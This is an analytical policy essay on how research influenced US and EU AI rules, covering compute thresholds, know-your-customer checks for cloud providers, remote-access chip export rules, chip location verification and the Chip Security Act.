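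TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that the European Commission told journalists it had chosen the 10^25 threshold to capture the current generation of frontier models. The Commission also said that lawmakers had never considered whether the threshold would apply to particular models such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. It's hard to see how anyone could set a threshold to capture the current generation without considering which models were in it.

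Negotiators reached the EU deal on 8 December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden's order. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the new category of "systemic risk" to the Commission and to proposals by Spain, which was chairing the talks between member states. The day after the deal, Hacker (2023) complained that the 10^25 threshold was too high, since only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and one or two other models seemed to exceed it. He cited a study by The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, so think-tank research was at least part of the debate. The American order may have encouraged the Europeans to use a compute threshold, but they set a different one.

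According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, SB 1047 "uses the same threshold" as Biden's executive order. The bill also copied the order's definition of a computing cluster almost word for word, including its reference to machines "transitively connected by data center networking" of over 100 gigabits per second.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave the committee his own argument for the 10^26 threshold. He said that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations, and that tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous abilities. Nobody could rule out such abilities in the next generation, he argued, so developers should start testing at 10^26. This is a sensible argument for a threshold above the models of early 2024, but it doesn't show why the threshold should be 10^26 rather than, say, 5 × 10^25.

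### Hooker's criticism

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others. Not every co-author endorsed every claim in the paper. A year later, Hooker published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

She mainly argues that the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing, because better data, training methods and model designs let developers get more ability from less compute. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats, and a year later other researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. She also points out that Meta's language model Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

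The Falcon example is less striking when measured in compute. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 operations, about five times Llama's 7 × 10^23. Hooker's point still holds, since the better model used less compute, but comparing parameter counts makes the gap look much larger than it was.

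*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute would. At that rate, a developer in October 2026, three years after Biden's order, could match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using a sixteenth of the compute. That is about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU threshold.

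Hooker also objects that models far below either threshold can cause harms such as toxic text and privacy leaks, and that developers could avoid the rules, which did not define exactly which operations to count. She recommends adjusting the threshold each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, and using it alongside an index that combines several measures of risk. But a developer could not know before training where the next year's threshold would fall, so her proposal loses one of the main advantages of counting compute. It would also cover some models every year, even if none was dangerous.

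### The reply from Heim and Koessler

Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute correlates with a model's errors, errors with abilities, and abilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and conclude that a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter". Crossing it should lead to reporting and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. Heim and Koessler also argue that most AI rules, such as those on discrimination or copyright, should not depend on compute at all.

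They compare training-compute thresholds to thresholds in existing rules. American environmental regulators check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before they pay for a full risk study. The EU sets stricter rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, without assuming that each one is harmful.

The disagreement is partly about what the rules require of models above the threshold. Biden's order required only reports, which makes a crude threshold fairly harmless. The policy writer Dean Ball makes much the same distinction in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He found the order's approach a "plausible first draft" for getting four big companies to talk to the government, but a poor basis for rules that impose real costs.

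The filter argument works well for harmless models above the threshold, because testing can clear them. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test them. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission add a model to its list regardless of compute. Biden's order had no such provision for individual models, although Commerce could have lowered the threshold for all models.

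Heim and Koessler's argument was weaker on what happens after pre-training. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning used so little. They estimated that improvements made after pre-training could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, but did not expect these to let a model skip several generations. A few months later OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more compute to reason before replying. Ball argued that this challenged the whole approach, because a model's abilities now depended partly on how much compute its user was willing to pay for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists compute used to answer, along with distillation and fine-tuning, among the ways to gain ability without crossing a threshold. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning but not the compute that a model uses to answer.

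Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold needs to catch only the first models with a new dangerous ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new risks will probably appear in those models first. That seems right, but models trained with less compute will later have the same ability, so the threshold serves as an early warning.

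### How many models pass the lines?

Heim and Koessler counted one model on the EU market in July 2024 whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, and a few others that had probably passed that threshold. No developer had reported passing 10^26. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 and estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, was above 10^26. Exact counts for late 2026 are hard to get because many developers no longer publish their training compute.

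*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold within months. Clark seems to have been right when he predicted in 2024 that the EU would end up regulating far more companies and systems than it had planned for.

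The Commission has the power to change the threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote for the Commission's research centre, proposed regular reviews and a procedure for adjusting the threshold. Four months before the Commission was due to start enforcing the rules, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had also urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

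Raising the threshold would reduce the paperwork, but better algorithms are an argument for lowering it, and no single number can satisfy both concerns. Some researchers have proposed "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could then refer to 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency, but there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticised the EU's reliance on a single number as a departure from its usual practice of writing rules that don't depend on a particular technology.

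Another proposal is to regulate large developers instead of large models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested basing the rules on features of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research. A large developer would then remain covered even if its best model took little compute to train. However, a small company with a dangerous model might escape the rules. A revenue test could also miss a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but not yet sold anything. California and New York have adopted only part of this idea, since they consider a developer's revenue only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

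### Why later laws kept 10^26

Research gave lawmakers good reasons to use compute thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that lawmakers rely on compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) says that a clear threshold is better for developers than a vague test with many parts, if lawmakers choose the measure carefully. Neither argument favours 10^26 over other compute thresholds.

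The timing suggests that later lawmakers took the number from earlier rules. In 2023 and early 2024, 10^26 was the next round number above the compute used to train any existing model. Biden's officials used it again in the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, and by then it was the standard American figure. By the time New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and California's governor signed SB 53 that September, developers had probably passed the threshold, and better algorithms had changed what a model trained with that much compute could do. A legislature applying Wiener's original reasoning would have had to look at the newest models and choose again.

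Legislatures have decent reasons to copy an existing threshold. A developer subject to several laws can do one calculation for all of them, and a legislature that picks a new figure has to defend it. The exact threshold also matters less once a revenue condition decides which companies bear the heaviest duties. But these are reasons for using the same number across laws, and they would apply equally to any other number Biden's staff had chosen.

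There is therefore a strong case that *Frontier AI Regulation* influenced how American law defines a dangerous model, and a weaker one that it supplied the 10^26 threshold. The paper gave that number only as an example, without recommending it, but the threshold has outlasted the order that first used it. When New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act in 2026, they replaced its $100 million cost condition with California's $500 million revenue test and kept the 10^26 threshold.

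## Customer checks for cloud computing providers

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them over the internet from a data centre abroad. American export controls long covered the shipping of chips but not their remote use. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a November 2023 rule required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even at an address outside the country. After that, a Chinese firm could not freely stock its own data centre in Malaysia with these chips, but it could still rent them in someone else's.

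One remedy is the know-your-customer check, which banks use against money laundering. A cloud provider, which rents out computers, would have to identify its customers and keep or report the information. President Trump ordered such checks in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers. AI researchers proposed them in 2023 to show governments who was training large models. The Commerce Department combined the two aims in a proposed rule in January 2024, but apparently never finalized it. The rule that now restricts renting by Chinese customers dates from November 2026 and works differently.

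### What a cloud provider would have to do

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, set out the AI version in most detail. Janet Egan was at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, who later defended compute thresholds, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their scheme has roughly six steps:

1. The provider counts the chip-hours each customer uses, as it already does for billing, and converts them into operations.
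2. It sets warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a compute threshold.
3. A customer approaching the threshold must identify itself, its directors and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.
4. The provider checks these details against government registries and asks what the computing is for.
5. It reports customers that fit a "high-risk" profile, such as those on the Entity List, those with close ties to a country of concern or those with unexplained funding.
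6. It keeps monitoring use, and cuts off anyone who reaches the threshold without passing the checks.

Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, about the compute used for GPT-4. Under Jack Clark's assumptions about the H100 chip, that is about 7 million chip-hours. A customer renting 10,000 chips would trigger the first warning after two weeks and reach the threshold after four.

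The provider never needs to look at the customer's data, but it cannot tell from chip-hours whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Developers also use computing power on experiments, so their total may be two to four times what the final training run needs. These limitations matter little for a scheme that only decides whom to check.

Evasion is a bigger problem. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits into smaller ones. An AI developer could likewise divide its work among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to catch this, though competition law might restrict such sharing. They also suggested government spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers. They wanted substantial penalties too, since banks had largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators fined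 the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. A provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export. A ban might also push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers and take business from American firms. They would have required a licence only for large amounts of computing sold to companies on the Entity List, and used the checks to find out whether anything stricter was necessary.

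### Trump's order against hackers

The older proposal, *Executive Order 13984* (2021), was a response to hackers who rented an American server, attacked from it and moved on before investigators could get a court order. It had nothing to do with AI. Trump signed it on 19 January, the day before he left office. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities. Providers would record names, addresses, national identification numbers, payment details and internet addresses. Commerce could also restrict accounts from a country or person linked to hacking.

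In the *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021), Trump's adviser described the order as closing a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". Two days after the signing, *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), a law firm's alert, warned that the order could expand the government's ability to track internet users.

The deadline passed in July 2021, under Biden. Commerce asked for comments that September but proposed no rule for more than two years. Biden promised in his March 2023 cybersecurity strategy to carry out Trump's order, and Commerce committed as a result to publish a proposed rule, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. Identity checks for foreign customers were therefore on the government's agenda months before Egan and Heim published.

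### Where the two ideas met

The AI version had several advocates by then. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for know-your-customer checks in May 2023. CSET researchers published options for controlling cloud access in June, and in July Representative Jeff Jackson introduced a bill to stop companies from supporting remote use of controlled chips in China.

Biden's executive order of 30 October extended Trump's scheme to AI. It directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large AI model that might help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity", a term defined in the 2021 order. Biden's staff had added this reporting duty to a legal framework for catching hackers, which may explain why the reporting criteria mention neither China's armed forces nor biological weapons.

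Commerce proposed one rule to implement both orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

| Question | Egan and Heim | Proposed rule | Already in the 2021 order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom must providers identify? | Customers near a compute threshold, and their beneficial owners | All foreign customers, however small, and their beneficial owners | Yes, but it did not mention beneficial owners |
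| What triggers a report? | A match with a high-risk profile | A foreign customer training a large AI model that could help hackers | No |
| Is there a compute figure? | No exact number, but about GPT-4's level at first | No; Commerce would publish technical conditions later | No |
| What about resellers? | Providers look into customers that sublet | Foreign resellers must run the same checks | Partly: it covered subletting and reseller accounts |
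| What happens to evaders? | Loss of access, and penalties for providers that deliberately break the rules | Civil or criminal penalties, and possible bans on accounts | Bans yes, penalties no |

Much of the proposed rule came from Trump's order. The rule's breadth makes sense as a measure against hackers, who may need only one cheap server for a few days. Commerce included free trials, proxy services and the networks that deliver web pages, none of which anyone would use to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim had recommended light checks for everyone and thorough ones for the largest users. The proposed rule added a report on the largest users but did not require a more thorough check of their identities.

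The two texts define a beneficial owner in nearly the same words, as someone with "substantial control" or at least 25 percent of the ownership. Egan and Heim were quoting a Treasury rule on company ownership that Commerce could also have copied, so the similarity is not good evidence that Commerce borrowed from them.

The decision to build on Trump's order is a better match, because Egan and Heim had explicitly recommended it. But they cite a Commerce press release that they consulted on 18 October 2023, so they finished the paper at most twelve days before Biden signed. By then, such a long order must have been almost fully drafted. An earlier draft of the paper could have reached the White House, or the idea could have come through RAND's contributions to the section containing the cloud provision. Officials could also have thought of it themselves, since Trump's order still needed an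 implementing rule.

Egan and Heim's trigger for reports was more practical than Commerce's because it relied on information that providers already had. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* quotes the proposed duty to report a transaction that "results or could result" in the training of such a model, which could describe almost any rental of a large cluster. Providers would have had to report when they knew of such a transaction, and Commerce counted deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge. Commerce could have fixed the broad wording by choosing a clear compute figure, and Biden's order contained an interim one of 10^26 operations.

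The proposal also applied only to American providers and the resellers of their services, so a Chinese company could have rented Nvidia chips from an independent Malaysian data centre without anyone having to report it. Better wording of the trigger would not have closed this gap. Even American providers would generally have had to report the training but would not have had to refuse the customer.

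### What the comments changed

Commerce received 21 comments on its 2021 notice and summarised them in the proposed rule without naming the commenters. Most warned that the checks would be a burden, and many wanted the government to weigh the cost against the security benefit. Some thought skilled hackers would get around identity checks, and others expected foreign customers to move to non-American providers. Commenters also worried about conflicts with European and Californian data-protection law. But many supported record-keeping across a wide range of cloud services, and some opposed any exemptions.

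These comments are the best-documented outside influence on the proposal. Trump's order had listed national identification numbers among the details to record, and Egan and Heim also wanted government-issued numbers. Commerce left them out, citing public feedback. It also accepted the argument that the rule should not cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers. This exemption made the rule even less useful against Chinese companies renting chips in Asia, although in 2021 the commenters were responding to an order about hackers.

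The comment period on the 2024 proposal closed on 29 April that year. There is no sign that Commerce issued a final rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page that pairs proposed rules with their final versions, showed no match in February 2026. Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed the basis for the AI reports but did not affect his own order on hackers. Commerce could therefore have finished the identity checks without the AI reports.

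### From customer checks to chip licences

Customer checks remained in export law instead. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the abandoned AI diffusion rule required cloud providers, in some circumstances, to ask whether a customer planned to export a trained model. When the Trump administration eased sales of chips such as the H200 to China in January 2026, it made customer checks a condition of the licences. The terms, published in the Federal Register (2026), require the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants must also list remote users in China and seven other places, as well as users elsewhere whose parent companies are headquartered in any of them.

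The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, much as it does for exports. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026. The bill would give the government power to stop a rental, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme was mainly meant to reveal who was renting.

The administration restricted rentals by controlling chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in China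 or one of those countries. Because it applies to chips sent anywhere, it covers the independent Malaysian data centre that the 2024 proposal would have missed.

Computing power counts as significant above a total score of 12 million on the performance measure from the 2022 chip controls. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. At the efficiency Clark assumed, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 2 × 10^25 operations, the level at which Egan and Heim would have started checking customers. The new limit can therefore affect much smaller projects than their proposal would have. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing between sites.

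Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

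### Does the 2026 rule owe anything to the proposals?

There is little evidence that the 2026 rule draws on Egan and Heim's proposal. Its performance score came from the 2022 controls, and its headquarters test came from the 2023 revision. Egan and Heim measured total operations rather than performance, and wanted licences only for companies on the Entity List. The rule applies to Chinese companies in general once the data centre passes the limit, so it is closer to the broad restriction they opposed, though a licence requirement is not quite a ban.

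The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own rule, and it may be an attempt to shift the blame. The Treasury enforces the banking checks that inspired Egan and Heim, but no public evidence shows that its officials used their work.

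Someone would almost certainly have tried to close the loophole without any think tank's help. Jackson had introduced his bill three months before Egan and Heim published, and anyone who knew that Chinese companies could rent the chips they were unable to buy could see the problem. Researchers may have alerted officials to it sooner, but the government took three more years to act.

The rule may still achieve some of what Egan and Heim wanted as a side effect. Operators can't tell whether a data centre is above the limit without finding out who its customers are and who owns them, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their customer checks. But the rule does not require regular reports on frontier AI training, which were the main purpose of Egan and Heim's scheme, and an American company training a model in the United States faces no new check.

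## Location checks in chips and the Chip Security Act

Export licences and customer checks both depend on buyers telling the truth about where a chip is going. Researchers have proposed building some of the enforcement into the chip itself through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which would let it prove where it is or stop it from working without a licence. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, originally required the simplest of these, location verification. Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December 2026, but Nvidia had already told some foreign customers to run its own location software.

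### Timing a reply from a chip

The simplest check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It needs a trusted server in a known place and a secret key stored inside the chip.

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key, producing a code that no other device can make, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number was new, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.

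If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had an average of 5 milliseconds for each direction. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light is about a third slower in glass, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre all the way, as most long-distance internet traffic does. Detours and processing time make the real distance shorter still.

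If the server were in Singapore, that reply would show that the chip was not in China. Hainan, the large island at China's southern end, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would be much less informative, because Guangzhou is only about 800 km away. Ruling out China from Hanoi would require a reply within about a millisecond, and ordinary network delays could cause a chip outside China to fail the check.

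A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't speed it up, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply, or none, might mean that someone has smuggled the chip, the network is congested, or the chip is switched off. Tim Fist, an engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in May 2025 that the checks would help officials separate chips that were probably where they should be from those worth investigating.

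The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device near the server. It also doesn't show who is using the chip or for what purpose, so a chip used remotely from another country would still pass a location check. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

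### What the researchers proposed

When the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it also asked the public for technical solutions that might let it exempt some chips. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024) took its subtitle from that request. Officials were therefore interested in the subject before the report appeared.

RAND's paper, whose authors included Lennart Heim, focused on limiting what a chip could do. Under "offline licensing", a chip would need a new digital licence after a certain amount of use and would stop working properly without one. Under the "fixed set" design, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a preset group of other chips, so a buyer could run a small cluster but not combine thousands of chips to train a frontier model. The paper presented both as a possible complement to export controls and called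 for more technical work.

The same month, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers. The paper argued that phones and data-centre chips already contained much of the necessary technology, such as hardware that accepts only software signed by the manufacturer, but that features able to withstand a foreign government with the chip in its own laboratory would take much longer to develop. It recommended government-backed research, paying people to try to break the mechanisms, and looser export rules to reward companies that adopted them.

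*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Aarne from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), came closest to the later bill. It recommended timed replies over satellite positioning, which is easy to fake, and suggested that a software update could probably add them to Nvidia's newer chips. If that was right, a government could require location checks without waiting for a new generation of chips. Aarne co-wrote both this report and the CNAS one, so the two are not fully independent support for the idea.

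### How many chips are smuggled?

The case for location checks depends on smuggling being common. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, put smuggling at tens of thousands of chips a year. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers must extrapolate from known cases. The CNAS estimate appeared a month after Cotton introduced his bill, so the published version cannot have prompted the bill, although IAPS had been writing about smuggling since 2023.

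Nvidia long denied that chip smuggling was a problem. In March 2025 Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning Washington think tank, published a report on smuggling that criticised the company. Hammond told The Wire China that Nvidia asked him for a meeting within an hour and then gave him "the whole song and dance about how there's no evidence of diversion". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying much the same in public.

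Huang told senators in December 2026 that he did "regretfully" believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* contrasted his answers to House members two days earlier, many of them "I do not recall", with years of assurances. The think tanks were right that smuggling was happening, though Huang's admission doesn't confirm any of their figures. Nvidia's quick call to Hammond shows that the company took his report seriously, but not whether legislators did.

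### What Cotton's bill required

The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the advanced chips and computers already subject to export controls. Sellers would have to add it before shipping to any foreign country, including allies. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user.

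The bill was more cautious about limiting how chips were used. Commerce and the Defense Department would have a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip was computing and to alter illegally acquired chips. If Commerce judged any of them appropriate, it would have two more years to require them. So Cotton proposed to mandate location checks, which IAPS thought existing chips could support, but to study the kind of mechanism RAND had described before deciding whether to require it.

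Later versions changed some of this.

| Question | Senate text of May 2025 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| How soon must Commerce act? | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What would satisfy the rule? | A mechanism that verifies location | One of several options, including timed replies or periodic on-site audits |
| Could the law lead to remote disabling? | Possibly, after a study | The law may not be read as requiring a kill switch |

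In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an operator could hide the evidence before inspectors arrived. Rehman assumes that the industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, got the deadlines extended. The association opposed the bill in March 2026, but Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, had already included the one-year deadline in an amendment he drafted in August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025). If lobbying explains the change, it must have happened earlier and less publicly.

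### Where did the bill come from?

The bill cites no think tank, and no draft or email showing who helped write it has become public, but its wording offers some evidence. Anyone might use the phrase "location verification", but "workload verification", the bill's term for checking what a chip is computing, is much less common outside research on AI governance. A drafter had probably read that research or consulted someone who had.

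The bill's incentives also partly match what CNAS had recommended. The bill would require Commerce to report each year on whether chips with the new mechanisms could qualify for looser export rules. Sen. Tom Cotton's office, in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*, presented the bill as a way to keep expanding access to American technology. But Commerce had raised the possibility of exemptions in 2023, before CNAS published, so the match doesn't show whether Cotton's staff had CNAS or Commerce in mind.

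The role of Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, makes it harder to credit the think tanks. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. A few days before Cotton introduced his bill, Foster told Reuters that he was planning one to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He then joined Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, in introducing the House companion bill on 15 May. Foster already knew enough about chips to understand that one can answer a signal, though he may have used the think tanks' work to persuade colleagues.

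The House committee on competition with China also claims some credit for the bill. According to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026), the committee said that the bill responded to concerns in its own report on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose AI model startled Washington in January 2025. The report, which concluded that DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips, came out in April 2025, early enough to influence the bill. The committee's two leaders, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, were among the House bill's original sponsors, so they could influence its text directly.

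Advocacy groups backed the bill after it was introduced. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to support it the day before they voted on 26 March 2026. The committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*, so the last-minute appeal can hardly have decided the result. A better reason for the urgency, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), is that a week earlier prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Huizenga also cited the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan in support of the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, but the bill was introduced before the plan was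 published.

### Nvidia's case against a mandate

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published the company's main argument under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that any built-in means of controlling a chip from outside would eventually give hackers a way in. He cited as a precedent the Clipper Chip, a 1990s device that would have let the US government decrypt private phone calls. Researchers found flaws in it. Nvidia also warned that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology.

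The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* applies the security argument to location checks too, saying they could compromise the systems that the chips power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill rules out requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, and names kill switches and geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area) as examples.

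That reply holds for the later text but not for the original Senate version of May 2025, which had no such clause and required Commerce to study ways to modify illegally acquired chips. Foster had also said openly that he wanted unlicensed chips not to start. Nvidia therefore had a reason to worry about kill switches in 2025, even if its slogan became less relevant as the bill changed.

The security objection is also much weaker against timed replies than against remote disabling, because a chip can sign a random number without accepting any other instruction from the server. The feature still adds code with access to a secret key, and a data centre that keeps its computers off the internet would have to open a connection. These drawbacks seem manageable. Independent testers could look for flaws, as CNAS had recommended for chip mechanisms generally, though a 180-day deadline would have left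 little time for that.

Nvidia's prediction about foreign distrust came partly true before any law passed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia could lose legal sales as a result. That risk does not justify leaving chips untracked if China is barred from having them, since buyers of smuggled chips have no claim to reassurance. But the bill covers exports to every country, and buyers in allied countries might reasonably dislike an American register of where their computers are.

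### Nvidia builds its own

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, seven months after Cotton introduced his bill. It lets customers track the performance of their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. The tool was optional, and Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers apparently disagreed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Foster, reports that company representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment,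 so the only source for the account is Foster, one of the bill's sponsors.

Nvidia's next move made Foster's account more believable. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes the tool as verifying the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. So Nvidia can locate chips when the owner cooperates. Checks that work against an owner who tampers with the software are harder to build, and the announcement does not show whether Nvidia has them. The requirement also does not cover large cloud companies or other foreign buyers.

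The announcement came three days before Huang's Senate hearing. Lawmakers were investigating sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. They were also investigating Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and denied giving the executive confidential information. He presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

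### The annual defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, which makes it an attractive place to attach measures that might stall on their own. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

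The measures have different targets, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains:

- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
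- The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, after giving allies 150 days to align their own controls. It is closest to the advice in CSET's early papers, which put equipment ahead of chips.

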